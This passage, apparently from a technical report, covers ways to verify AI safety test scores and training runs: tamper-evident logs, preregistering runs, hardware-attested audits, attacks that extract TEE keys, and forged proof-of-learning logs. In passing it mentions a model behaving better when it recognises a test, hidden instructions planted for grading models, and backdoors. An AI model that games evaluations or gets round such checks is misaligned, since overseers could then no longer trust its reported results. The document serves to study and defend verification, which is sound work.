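Witnesses check a log only occasionally, and between checks the entries are protected by the logging machine's own key. If that is an ordinary signing key, someone who steals it today can rewrite yesterday's entries and sign them again with yesterday's date. Forward security prevents this by using a different key for each entry and destroying it after use.

In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the logging machine starts with a secret key, *A*₀, which it shares with a trusted machine somewhere else. For each entry *j*, it works out the latest value in the hash chain and uses the key *A*ⱼ to compute a code from that value. The code works much like a signature, except that the same secret key both makes and checks it. The machine then computes the next key by hashing the present one:

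*A*ⱼ₊₁ = H(*A*ⱼ)

After writing each entry, the logging machine hashes the key *A*ⱼ and overwrites it with the result. Nobody knows a practical way to run a good hash function backwards, so an intruder who arrives after this step for entry 100 finds the key for entry 101 but cannot recover the key for entry 100. The trusted machine still has *A*₀, so it can calculate every key in turn and check the code on each entry. If the intruder arrives after the logging machine has written entry 100 but before it has replaced the key, the intruder can alter that entry too without being detected.

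This scheme gives an AI developer good protection against a hacker or AI agent that takes over the logging machine, but gives outsiders much less protection against the developer. It assumes that the machine destroys its old keys, and a developer that saved a copy of *A*₀ on the first day could recompute them all and rewrite the whole log. Whoever runs the trusted machine could do the same, so they should not have a stake in the results.

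Outsiders cannot check the codes without the secret key. In a message reproduced in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), Kelsey says that Jason Holt later made the idea far more practical by extending it to digital signatures. With signatures, anyone who has the public key can check the log.

### False entries and missing endings

In the message that Travis H. reproduced, Kelsey cautions that such logs are useful only if the machine records events accurately. If a tester records 0.819 for a run that scored 0.319, the hash chain, the Merkle tree and the timestamp will all preserve the false score. Falsified transcripts, such as those in a 2026 incident at OpenAI, would also pass every check if someone falsified them before they were logged.

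No form of logging can fix this. Birkholz and colleagues write that registering a statement proves only that its issuer produced it. Fixing the problem requires other evidence, such as a repeat of the test or records from a separate recorder that the tested system cannot reach. A log does at least make corrections visible. An issuer that discovers an error adds a new statement about the same product, and the old one stays next to it.

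Cutting off the end of a log is a different attack because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. In the toy example, the first two scores form a chain with a head of 40, and nothing in it shows that a third score existed. Intruders have a particular reason to cut the end, since the latest entries record the break-in.

Forward security limits what an intruder can do to earlier entries after taking over the machine. Suppose an intruder takes over after entry 100 and deletes the last five entries. The intruder holds the key for entry 101 but cannot write a valid entry 96, and so can only leave the log unfinished. Schneier and Kelsey therefore have the machine write a closing record at the end of every log and then destroy the final key, so a log without a closing record is either still running or missing its end.

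A witness that recorded 100 entries at its last visit will notice at its next visit if any of them are missing, but entries added between the two visits may be deleted without trace. According to Schneier and Kelsey, the more often the owner expects a break-in, the more often the machine should send its entries elsewhere. A daily visit from a witness would be too infrequent for a dangerous-capability test that lasts an afternoon.

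### Selective reporting and registration in advance

The hardest omission to detect is a run that nobody logged. Suppose a test measures whether a model can help with a dangerous task, and the developer considers any score below a threshold safe. The model's answers are partly random, so its score varies between runs, and it stays below the threshold in half of them. The developer runs the test five times and publishes one score below the threshold.

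If a model has a 50% chance of reaching the failure threshold in each of five independent runs, the chance that all five reach it is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or 1 in 32. The chance that at least one run looks safe is 31 in 32, about 97%. A report that includes only that run can be accurate, signed, timestamped and unaltered, and readers will still conclude that the model is safe when it fails half the time.

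Repeated runs can produce a reassuring report even for a much more dangerous model. If a model stays below the threshold in only one run out of ten, five runs give a 41% chance of at least one safe-looking result. With 27 runs, the number of private variants in the Chatbot Arena case, the chance is 94%.

The remedy is for the developer to register each run before it starts by putting a signed entry in a transparency log with the run's number, the hash of the model's weights, the version of the test and the threshold. When the run ends, the developer adds the result and refers back to that entry. In the example, readers would find five registrations and one result, and would ask about the other four runs. They could not be sure that those four went badly, but they could reasonably count each one as a failure until the developer produced its result.

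Two existing systems, neither designed for AI tests, contain parts of this idea. Certificate Transparency lets an authority announce a certificate in the log before issuing it. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the logging machine must commit its first key to the trusted machine at the start, and the trusted machine then expects a complete log. If the start-up fails, the logging machine must record the failure and its reason. Otherwise an intruder could delete an entire log and claim that logging had never started. A register of AI tests would need the same rule for crashed runs, or a developer could dismiss any bad result as a crash.

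Registration also works only if readers insist on it. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers may register some statements and withhold others, and say readers should not accept a signed statement without a receipt from a service they trust. For evaluations, the rule would be to ignore any result without an earlier registration. Regulators and large customers are in the best position to enforce this rule because developers want something from them.

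A developer could still try to get around the rule by registering the five runs under different model names or with different services, so that each reader finds only one. SCITT statements have a subject field that groups everything about one product. Readers could require developers to put the hash of the weights in that field and to register every run with a single service chosen in advance.

The developer could also run the test privately five times, register a run afterwards and then submit the safe-looking result as if it were new. The order of entries in the log would not expose this, because the log records when the developer registered the run, not when the run took place. One defence is to make the test depend on a number generated after registration. For example, the test software could use the first root that the log publishes after the registration to choose which questions to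 ask and in what order. Readers could check the transcript against that root. A developer with an earlier safe-looking result would then have to run the test again, with the same 50% chance of failure as before.

Registration prevents a developer from publishing a lucky rehearsal as the official result, but it does not reveal private rehearsals. The developer can still use them to adjust the model until it passes more often, and can keep any dangerous results to itself. To find out about these rehearsals, an outsider would need evidence from the machines that ran them.

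## Hardware as the signer of evaluation results

A test that runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) can put its own result into the statement that the hardware signs. The reader then has a score whose signature no employee of the developer applied. The argument for relying on such a signature has four premises:

- The chip measures what it loads, so the reader knows which software ran.
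- Nobody can extract the chip's signing key, so only a genuine chip could have signed.
- The measured software computes the score.
- No person can alter the result before it reaches the reader.

If all four premises are true, a valid signature shows that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, even if the developer wanted a different score. Each premise is only partly true. The premise about the key is the weakest, because in October 2025 researchers extracted such keys with equipment costing less than $1,000.

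### An attested test, step by step

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan et al., 2026) describes the general method. A public program *f* takes a public input *x* and a secret input *s*, and produces the output *r* = *f*(*x*, *s*). When the program loads, the hardware records its hash, *m*. When the program finishes, it computes *d* = H(*x* ‖ *r*), a hash of the public input and output together, and the hardware signs *m* and *d*. A reader hashes the published program to check *m*, hashes the public input and output to check *d*, and verifies the signature with the hardware platform's public key. The reader never sees *s*, which can be an entire AI model.

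Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, apply this method to safety tests. The four Cambridge researchers assume that the developer will not hand over its weights and that the auditor will not hand over the questions, since a developer who has seen them could cheat. Their protocol works as follows:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test's code and data.
2. The TEE starts from a published software image and creates a new pair of encryption keys. The hardware signs the public key together with a hash of the image.
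3. The developer and the auditor check this signature. The developer then encrypts the model so that only this TEE can open it, and the auditor does the same with the test.
4. The TEE decrypts both and runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area that keeps any malicious code in either file away from the rest of the software.
5. The test's code produces a single overall result. The TEE hashes the model and the test, and the hardware signs a statement linking the two hashes to the result.
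6. The TEE sends the result and the statement to a transparency log and shuts down.

A user can check the result later, while using the model. The developer loads the model into another TEE, which has already fetched the signed statement from the log. This TEE hashes the model and shuts down if the hash does not match the one in the statement. The user sends an encrypted question and receives the answer with a new signed statement, which links the model's hash, the question, the answer and the test result. If the answer is dangerous, the user can prove to a regulator that the audited model gave it. Users would then know which model a name like "gpt-4o" refers to, but only if the developer is willing to serve customers from TEEs.

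According to the paper's text, the signature covers the result, but at the fifth step of the printed pseudocode the hardware signs only the two hashes. The result is published separately, so if a programmer followed the pseudocode literally, somebody could change a published 0.319 to 0.819 and the signature would remain valid. This is probably a slip, since adding one value to one line would fix it, but it is a good reason to check exactly which values a hardware signature covers.

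### Speed and price

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE service. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, with its weights compressed to 4 bits each to save memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered multiple-choice questions, summaries and toxic language. For comparison, they repeated the tests on ordinary processors without a TEE, and on a graphics chip with a 16-bit version of the model. Speed is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

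| | TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, 4 cores | No TEE, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The paper gives the prototype's cost as 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that figure is based on the price without a TEE ($2.61, compared with $0.12 for the GPU). The paper's price with a TEE is $5.80, about 48 times the GPU price.

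The difference in speed matters more for tests that generate more text. The median summary was 38 tokens long, so 500 summaries come to about 19,000 tokens, which would take nearly three hours in the TEE and about a minute and a half on the GPU. A test in which an AI agent wrote a million tokens would take more than six days in the TEE and less than an hour and a half on the GPU.

Most of this delay comes from running without a GPU. On the same four cores, the TEE was only about 10% slower than an ordinary processor, although it cost more than twice as much because it needed a larger rented machine. Some newer GPUs, such as NVIDIA's H100, have their own protections. Schnabl and colleagues had not built a version that uses them, but they expect it to cost as little as five times ordinary GPU inference. They also note that these protections did not yet extend across several GPUs, which the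 largest models need. The prototype that Jin and colleagues built in 2026 avoids the problem by leaving the model outside the TEE. Google's August 2026 pilot with Gemini at least shows that a large developer considers testing inside a TEE practical enough to try.

In an optional first step of the protocol, a TEE compresses the model and signs a link between the hashes of the full and compressed versions. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could then test the compressed model and release the full one, presenting the test as a valid approximation. The signature proves that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. In the prototype, their rates of toxic answers were close, but their multiple-choice accuracy differed by 7.5 percentage points.

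### What the chip measures

A hash is useful only to a reader who knows which software it belongs to. Schnabl and colleagues propose publishing the TEE's base software with build instructions, so that anyone can build a copy and compare the hashes. The test has to stay secret, so the public sees only its hash and must trust the regulator that the test is sensible. The regulator therefore vouches for part of the evidence even when the chip is the only signer.

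The measurement can also miss software that runs. The survey *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* compares the three largest cloud providers. Its author works at Ritual, a company that builds on TEEs. According to the survey, Google publishes the firmware that starts a protected machine only as a binary, without source code. The host computer also passes configuration tables to the protected machine, and these can contain code that the machine will execute. Google signs no reference values for these tables, so customers have nothing to compare them with.

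On Microsoft's Azure, the chip measures a layer of Microsoft's software, and that layer measures the customer's operating system. Microsoft has published the layer's source code, but outsiders cannot confirm that the running copy matches it. On Amazon's service, Amazon signs the attestation. The survey concludes that customers of all three have to trust the operator. That is acceptable for a company worried only about hackers, but less so for a regulator checking a model that the operator made.

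### Keys extracted from fully updated machines

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) summarise an attack they disclosed in October 2025. With physical access to a server and control of its operating system, they observed the encrypted traffic between the processor and its memory and worked out secret keys from it. Their equipment, some of it bought second-hand, cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

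Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes an attack as defeating the latest protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. The Intel machines the researchers attacked had every security update and received the highest rating from Intel's own checks. Anyone holding a key from such a machine can sign whatever they like on any computer. According to the survey from Ritual, the researchers forged an attestation with nonsensical measurements, and it still passed at the highest rating. They also extracted signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine on an AMD processor. For NVIDIA, they presented the attestation of another computer's GPU as their own and ran work without any protection.

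This means a developer with one extracted key could sign an evaluation report without ever running the test. The report would contain the hash of the right model, the hash of the right test and a score of 0.819, and it would pass every check described so far.

The attack does not apply to the Cambridge prototype in the same form, because Amazon's signing key does not depend on Intel's or AMD's memory encryption. The prototype may still be vulnerable to someone with physical access, however. Schnabl and colleagues write that full-memory encryption protects data in use from physical attackers, but the Ritual survey states that Nitro has no memory encryption and does not protect against an Amazon insider with physical access. If the survey is right, trusting a score from the prototype requires trusting Amazon's guards and staff.

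The chipmakers do not regard these physical attacks as a fault in their products. Intel confirms in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks remain outside the scope of its protections. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for planning no fix. Chuang and colleagues add that, according to Intel, no update can change the memory encryption in processors already sold. They expect such attacks to work for the foreseeable future.

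The researchers put an automated demonstration online that produced fake attestations with a genuine key. In November 2025 Intel updated its lists of revoked certificates, so these fakes should now fail if the verifier has downloaded a list from after 9 November. The sample checking tool that came with the demonstration contains an older list and still accepts them. Revocation also depends on Intel learning that a key has been taken. The researchers reported theirs to Intel, but a developer who extracted a key to forge its own test scores would not report it.

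### When the developer owns the machines

Intel and AMD design server TEEs for data centres, where they expect the operator to keep intruders away from the hardware. This works well for a bank that rents a protected machine from a cloud company, because the company's guards keep out anyone who wants the bank's data. In an AI evaluation, the party with the strongest motive to forge a score may own the building and employ the guards. That party could forge the score with a key extracted from any similar machine, without attacking the one that runs the test, unless the verifier accepts only particular machines.

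An attestation does not normally show where the machine is or who controls it. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, a July Internet-Draft by Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), proposes a remedy. An endorsement is a signed statement that a specific Intel machine belongs to a named owner. The signer is the owner, a cloud company or whoever manages the machines, not Intel. A verifier compares the machine's identifier in the endorsement with the one in the attestation, and learns the owner's name if they match.

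The endorsement helps only if the owner has no stake in the score. If it shows that the developer owns the machine that tested its own model, the reader learns that the developer had both a motive to tamper with the result and access to the machine. A university or an independent hosting company would be a better owner. The reader also has to trust the endorsement's signer. Even a trustworthy endorsement can become outdated, because the format has no built-in way to revoke it before it expires. The default lifetime in Intel's software is five years, and a machine could change owners several times before then.

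Other proposals use evidence from the data centre that houses the chip. Flashbots' *Mind The Gap* describes a protocol that combines the chip manufacturer's root of trust with one from the data-centre operator. In Proof of Cloud, which the Ritual survey also covers, people check that specific hardware is under a particular provider's control. Only this human tier is in operation, and checking machines one at a time is slow. In both cases, the value of the chip's signature depends on what an organisation or a person has said about the chip.

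Hardware attestation still has some value against a developer with physical access to the machines. One employee can change a score in an ordinary results file in a few seconds. According to the survey, an attack like TEE.fail in a guarded data centre needs several people, any of whom could later talk. But the survey also notes that the attack itself takes about 15 minutes, and a developer that owns thousands of servers can take one into a back room. The developer's fear of a whistleblower may therefore be a better safeguard than the encryption.

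Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware, so that each reader can choose which attestation to believe. A forger would then have to defeat every type of chip. However, the model and the test would be exposed if even one of the TEEs leaked. Chuang and colleagues broke protections on both Intel and AMD machines, so the extra safety would come mainly from having different owners rather than different chips.

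### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in the chip, which avoids the problem of physical access. The developer proves a statement such as "there are weights with fingerprint *h* for which the model answers question *x* with *y*" without revealing the weights. A false statement should fail the check on any machine, so it does not matter who owns the computer.

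Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of the work in a language model is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that

(1 2; 3 4) × (5 6; 7 8) = (19 22; 43 50)

where a semicolon starts a new row. The checker picks two random numbers, say 2 and 1, and multiplies the second matrix by them to get 16 and 22. Multiplying the first matrix by 16 and 22 gives 60 and 136. The checker then multiplies the claimed answer by 2 and 1, and also gets 60 and 136, so the claim passes. If the developer had written 23 instead of 22, the last step would have given 61 and exposed the error.

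This saves no work on a matrix with two rows. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the ordinary way of multiplying takes about 69 billion multiplications and the check takes about 50 million, roughly 1,400 times fewer. The developer must commit to an answer before learning the random numbers, because a developer who already knew they were 2 and 1 could change the top row to 20 and 20, which also gives 60.

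The checker in this example sees all the numbers. In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer commits to hidden numbers and proves that they would pass similar checks. Producing that proof takes far more computation than running the model, and a proof of a benchmark score would have to cover every token of every answer and the code that grades the answers.

In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) calls proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters computationally prohibitive and treats them as a medium- to long-term alternative to TEEs. Schnabl and colleagues describe one proof system for model evaluations as orders of magnitude slower. Neither paper measures this overhead itself, and Bicakci and Schnabl's group both propose TEE designs, so they have some reason to stress the drawbacks of proofs. But their view fits the estimate of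 five to ten years in Ansari's survey of cloud services. For now, proofs are more realistic for small models, or for a small part of a calculation, than for a full safety test of a leading model.

### Correct software and wrong scores

Even with a perfect chip or proof, people still set the scoring rules, as in the hospital example with the faulty test harness. In the Cambridge prototype, the compressed model sometimes gave answers that the software could not read as A, B, C or D. The accuracy is 51.4% if those answers count as wrong and 57.4% if they are left out. The software also skipped any prompt that was too long for the model's settings. The hardware would sign either percentage, so a reader would need to see the scoring code to know how the auditor had treated the unreadable answers.

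Tests that use a second AI model as the grader need even more care. Bicakci's design, for public agencies that use a model to help score grant applications, faces similar problems. The TEE signs a bundle that links the application, the scoring rubric, the grading model and the output. He writes that this certifies that the correct model processed an unmodified input, not that the decision was good. Applicants might hide instructions to the grading model in their documents, for example as white text on a white page. Software outside the TEE therefore cleans each document first and records hashes of the original and cleaned versions, with a list of anything suspicious. An evaluator who used a model to grade transcripts would need the same precaution, because the model under test writes the text that the grader reads.

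Proof-of-guardrail, a system built by Jin and colleagues, shows that running a check is different from passing a meaningful one. A guardrail is a filter that examines an AI agent's inputs, answers or use of tools. A developer can claim to run one without doing so. Jin and colleagues therefore run the guardrail inside a TEE, which signs a statement with each answer to show that the published guardrail was in place.

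In their tests, the checks caught all ten changes to the guardrail's code, all 100 to the signed statement and all 100 to the answer. The TEE slowed the guardrail and the agent's answers by 25% to 38%, and signing took another tenth of a second. Renting the machine cost 18.5 times as much as renting a basic one, but still less than 20 cents an hour.

The guardrail was much less reliable than the proof that it had run. In the content-safety test, it caught only 54% of the unsafe cases, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. Its code is public, so a dishonest developer could look for harmful answers that get past it. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise a proof-of-guardrail as a proof of safety.

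The agent's language model and the model used by the content-safety guardrail both ran outside the TEE, on a commercial service. The measured code fixes which service to contact, but the reader has to trust that service to run the model it names. An evaluator who attested only a test harness would have the same problem.

### What people can still change

The TEE should keep people from altering the model, the questions or the score while the test is running. People still choose the test, prompts and settings beforehand, and somebody may be able to block the result afterwards. For example, a Nitro Enclave communicates through its host computer, whose operator can cut the connection. Schnabl and colleagues' analysis doesn't cover attackers who only block communication.

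Repeated runs therefore remain a problem. Three versions of the prototype used the same compressed model, but their multiple-choice accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 52.6%. The paper attributes these small differences to random word sampling. A developer could block the results of all but its best run, and the TEE cannot count the attempts because it has no permanent storage and starts with an empty memory each time.

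The Cambridge protocol contains a useful safeguard against this, although the paper presents it as a way to keep the test secret. The auditor must encrypt the test separately for each new TEE. A developer without a copy of the test therefore cannot run it privately beforehand, and the auditor knows how many runs have started, much as if the developer had registered each one in advance. The safeguard fails for public benchmarks, which the developer can run at any time. It also fails if the auditor is careless or on the developer's side, so the completeness of the evidence depends on a person or organisation rather than the chip.

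The hardware also would not detect it if the model recognised the test and behaved better than usual, and the signature on the score would be just as valid.

### TRACE

Each of these prototypes has its own format, so a regulator would need different software to check each one. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a common format for hardware-attested records of AI agents. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced on 25 August that it would take over governance of the format. The company OPAQUE contributed the specification after developing it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute.

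*TRACE v0.1* (2026), a software package's page, shows a sample record. The record contains the model's name and the hash of its weights, the hardware's measurement of the software, the hash of the policy the agent was supposed to follow, and the hash and length of the list of tools the agent used. It also includes a verifier's verdict and a link to an entry in a transparency log. The format builds on existing standards, including SCITT for the log. It is a developer preview, and its maintainers warn that they may make incompatible changes.

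TRACE would suit an evaluator who needs to show which software ran during an agent's test, but it is not a format for evaluation reports. Its sample record has no field for a score or test version. It lists a model from Anthropic, and a customer who uses that model through a hosted service would have to rely on Anthropic or the host for the hash of its weights.

The first version accepts attestations from hardware made by Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, the three makers whose protections Chuang and colleagues got around. The sample record does not identify the machine's owner. A reader who suspects that the developer had physical access would have to learn who owns the machine from another source, such as one of the ownership endorsements that Intel's engineers have proposed.

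## Proving what happened in a training run

Formats such as TRACE can document the software an AI agent runs on. A training run is harder to document because it can use thousands of chips for months, and most of the evidence about it comes from a log the developer writes. The developer can hash, timestamp and sign the log so that any later change will show, but this does not prove that the training took place. Outsiders get better evidence from re-execution, in which they take the saved weights and data from one point in the log, repeat the next stretch of training, and compare their result with the weights the developer logged.

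### A valid log of a run that never took place

A very small example shows why signatures are not enough. Suppose a model has a single weight, which starts at 0. At each step, the training program averages a batch of numbers and moves the weight halfway towards that average. The first batch is 7 and 9, so the weight moves from 0 to 4. The second batch, 4 and 8, moves it to 5, and the third, 1 and 5, moves it back to 4. An accurate log contains the three batches and the weights 0, 4, 5 and 4.

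Suppose another developer copied a rival's final weight of 4. The developer writes a log with the same three batches and the invented weights 0, 1, 2 and 4, and chains and signs the entries. Every hash and signature is valid, but a reader who repeats the first step gets a weight of 4, while the log has 1.

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training ledger that has this limit. The ledger is meant to let people who sell training data show how much it improved a model. It starts with a commitment to the list of documents and the initial weights. At each step or chosen checkpoint, a new entry records the batch's document IDs, some test measurements and a hash of the new weights. A hash chain links the entries.

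An auditor checks that the document list matches the commitment, that the chain is intact, that the first and last weights are the expected ones, and that the measurements agree with the entries. Xu and colleagues state that these checks do not independently verify that anyone carried out the training correctly. The invented log would pass all four checks if its author kept the figures consistent.

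As the paper describes the ledger, the commitment covers only the documents' IDs, so a developer could rewrite a document without changing any hash. Hashing the text, as the paper does in its general description of the method, would fix this.

### Proof-of-learning

In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues turned re-execution into a protocol for settling disputes over who trained a model and for checking the work of contractors who do part of a company's training.

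Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, give a compact definition of a valid log. The log is a sequence of pairs (*θ*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ), where *θ*ᵢ is the model's weights at step *i* and *x*ᵢ is the batch of data for that step. The update function *g* takes weights and a batch and returns new weights. The function *d* measures the distance between two sets of weights, and *ε* is the tolerance. The log is valid if, for every *i*,

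*d*(*θ*ᵢ₊₁, *g*(*θ*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)) ≤ *ε*

Each recomputed step must be within *ε* of the logged one. In the toy model, *g* moves the weight halfway to the batch average and *d* is the difference between two numbers. Every distance in the honest log is 0. In the invented log, the first distance is 3, so the log fails under any tolerance below 3.

Saving a large model's weights after every step would take too much storage. Jia and colleagues therefore save them every *k* steps and apply the test to the whole segment between two saved copies. Their protocol has four stages:

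1. During training, the developer records which data went into each batch, hashes of those data, the settings and every *k*th set of weights.
2. The developer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes or timestamps it.
3. The verifier checks that the starting weights look random, or that they came from an earlier model with its own proof.
4. In each epoch (one pass through the data), the verifier re-runs the segments in which the weights moved furthest.

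The check on the starting weights is meant to catch a thief who trains a stolen model for a few more steps and claims the stolen weights were a lucky random start. In tests on two image classifiers, the weights stopped looking random after an average of seven training steps for one model and one step for the other, when both models were still barely better than guessing.

The protocol targets the largest movements because honest updates tend to be small, and a forger who skips work is likely to leave a jump. Targeting them also saves computation. The classifiers took 390 steps per epoch, so a developer who saved the weights every 39 steps would have ten segments per epoch, and re-running one segment per epoch would take a tenth of the original training computation.

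### Why two honest runs differ

The tolerance is necessary because the same training program can give slightly different results each time it runs. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds to 100 after adding each 0.4, so the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds that to 101. A graphics chip splits a sum among many small processors, and the order in which it combines their results can vary from run to run and from one type of chip to another.

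These differences grow during training. Jia and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 classifier for 78,000 steps, then repeated the run from the same starting weights with the same data in the same order. The two final models were about 96% as far apart as two models that shared only their design and training data. When the researchers restarted from the logged weights at every step, the largest error was about 0.1% of that distance. Re-execution therefore works on short segments but not on a whole run.

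Software can force a chip to do its arithmetic in a fixed order. PyTorch, a common training library, has settings for this, which reduced the gap between the two full runs from 96% to 57%. They also slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. They did not help with the other classifier, ResNet-50, probably because they did not control its main source of randomness.

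Fully reproducible training would be much more useful. The tolerance could be zero, and the verifier could compare hashes instead of huge weight files. If a complete re-run ended differently, the two parties could find the first step where they disagreed by comparing hashes at the halfway point, then halfway through the remaining half, and so on. This takes at most 17 comparisons for 78,000 steps. Even exact reproduction would not expose a developer that started from stolen weights and trained honestly from there, because every logged step would be genuine.

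### How forged logs passed

Jia and colleagues argued that a forger who works backwards from the final weights has to do at least as much computation as the original training required. Other researchers soon found ways to forge a log with less computation. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) reviews these attacks. They are possible because a forger who already has the final weights doesn't have to search for good ones, as honest training does, and needs only a plausible route to them.

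An attacker can shorten the training path by choosing initial weights close to the final ones. The check that the initial weights are random is statistical, and according to Choi and colleagues it is loose enough to exploit.

A forger can also invent the data. In the toy model, the weights 0, 1, 2 and 4 failed with the original batches. But the forger can replace those batches with 1 and 3, then 2 and 4, then 5 and 7. These average 2, 3 and 6, so training on them moves the weight from 0 to 1, then to 2, then to 4, and every step passes with a distance of zero. With a real model, an attacker can push the weights in the desired direction by adding carefully chosen noise to the data or by putting genuine data in a helpful order.

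A fixed tolerance also lets a forger pass off invented steps as real ones. Suppose the reported training rule moves the weight only a thousandth of the way to the batch average, and the tolerance is 0.1. With the weight at 3.90 and a batch average of 8, an honest step leads to 3.9041. A forger writes 3.98 instead. The gap is 0.076, so the entry passes even though the forger computed nothing. Fifty invented steps of 0.08 would take the weight from 0 to 4.

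Choi and colleagues use a stricter test from later work by Fang and co-workers. It divides the gap by the average distance the weights moved in the two versions. Here the weights moved 0.0041 in one version and 0.08 in the other, so the result is about 1.8, whereas an honest segment would score close to zero.

Checking only the largest movements also lets a forger who knows the rule run those few segments honestly and invent the rest, so it is safer for the verifier to choose at least some segments at random.

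Forgery can also hide what a model learned from. Kong and colleagues studied the case of a model owner who trained on a particular item and wants to deny it. For each batch containing the item, the owner looks for another batch without it that changes the weights in nearly the same way. In the toy model, the owner can hide the 8 in the second batch by replacing 4 and 8 with 5 and 7. The average is still 6, and the weight still moves from 4 to 5.

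Kong and colleagues forged valid logs that each hid one training item. They could do this for at least 98.8% of the items in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The method failed for unusual items, which have no close substitutes. The results show that a log can pass re-execution and still be wrong about the data. A developer accused of training on test questions could use such a log in its defence. Because the models were small and each log hid only one item, the results do not show that a developer could hide a whole library of pirated books.

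### Proof-of-training-data

Proof-of-learning is designed to stop only forgers who want to spend less than the original training cost. This makes sense for a thief, but a company hiding a rule violation may be willing to pay twice as much. Choi and colleagues therefore set a harder goal, called proof-of-training-data. The developer has to convince a verifier that a particular dataset produced the model, and the protocol should resist any computationally feasible attack. They do not claim to have achieved this. They call their methods heuristic, meaning that the methods work in tests but have not been proven secure.

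Their main defence takes away the developer's choice of starting weights and data order. The developer hashes every item in the dataset, joins the hashes to a random number of its own and hashes the result:

*s* = H(H(*d*₁) ‖ H(*d*₂) ‖ … ‖ H(*d*ₐ) ‖ *r*)

Here *d*₁ to *d*ₐ are the data items and *r* is the developer's number, which lets the developer use the same dataset for more than one run. Public programs then turn the seed *s* into the starting weights and the order of the data. The verifier can repeat the calculation and test whether the saved weights fit that order.

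This prevents the forgery with invented batches. The forger has to finalise the data before learning the order, and changing a single character of the data produces a completely different order. If the seed puts 5 and 7 first, then 1 and 3, then 2 and 4, the toy weight goes from 0 to 3, then to 2.5 and 2.75, and never reaches 4. The forger can try other values of *r*, but its 32 bits allow only about 4.3 billion, while just 20 data items can be ordered in about 2.4 billion billion ways, and real datasets have millions of items. The same defence blocks the batch substitution that Kong and colleagues used.

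The other new tool relies on the fact that a model usually predicts text better just after training on it, and that this advantage then fades. Choi and colleagues measure the advantage by subtracting the model's error on a given item from its average error on text it has never seen. If a developer reports the true data, the advantage should peak at the first set of weights saved after the model trained on that item.

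They tested the idea on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters (individual weights), which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 times. They also used published copies of open models from the Pythia family, with up to one billion parameters. The peaks appeared where expected and were clearer in larger models. The check needs 1% of the data and adds about 1.3% to the computation used in the original training, so a verifier can apply it to every segment.

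The memory test caught logs containing intermediate weights made by blending two real sets. It also distinguished accurately reported segments from ones in which the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the reported data. But it cannot detect data the developer secretly added, because the verifier does not know which items to test. When the researchers added computer code amounting to 5% of one segment's data, the memory test showed nothing unusual, but re-running the segment revealed the difference.

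The methods can miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, so they cannot rule out copyright violations or a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off. They also do not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because nobody can hash the data before the model makes the attempts. This limitation matters more than it did in 2023 because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning for their leading models.

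### The odds of a spot check

A verifier who cannot re-run everything can re-run segments chosen at random. If 1% of the segments are false, each choice has a 99% chance of missing them, so the chance that 100 choices include at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 300 choices, it rises to about 95%.

| Share of segments that are false | 10 re-runs | 100 re-runs | 300 re-runs | 1,000 re-runs |
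|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Spot checks are efficient against widespread fabrication because the odds of catching it hardly depend on the length of the log. A sample of 300 re-runs works about as well when it covers 0.3% of a 100,000-segment log as when it covers 3% of a 10,000-segment log. Spot checks are poor at finding a single bad segment, however. If a developer planted a backdoor in one of 10,000 segments, 300 re-runs would have only a 3% chance of including it.

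The developer must also commit to the whole log before anyone chooses the segments. Otherwise, it could do honest work only on the segments it knows will be checked. The table gives the chance of picking a false segment, but the verifier might not recognise that it is false. A segment with invented data can still reproduce perfectly, so random checks need to be combined with a safeguard such as the fixed data order.

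### SciCheck

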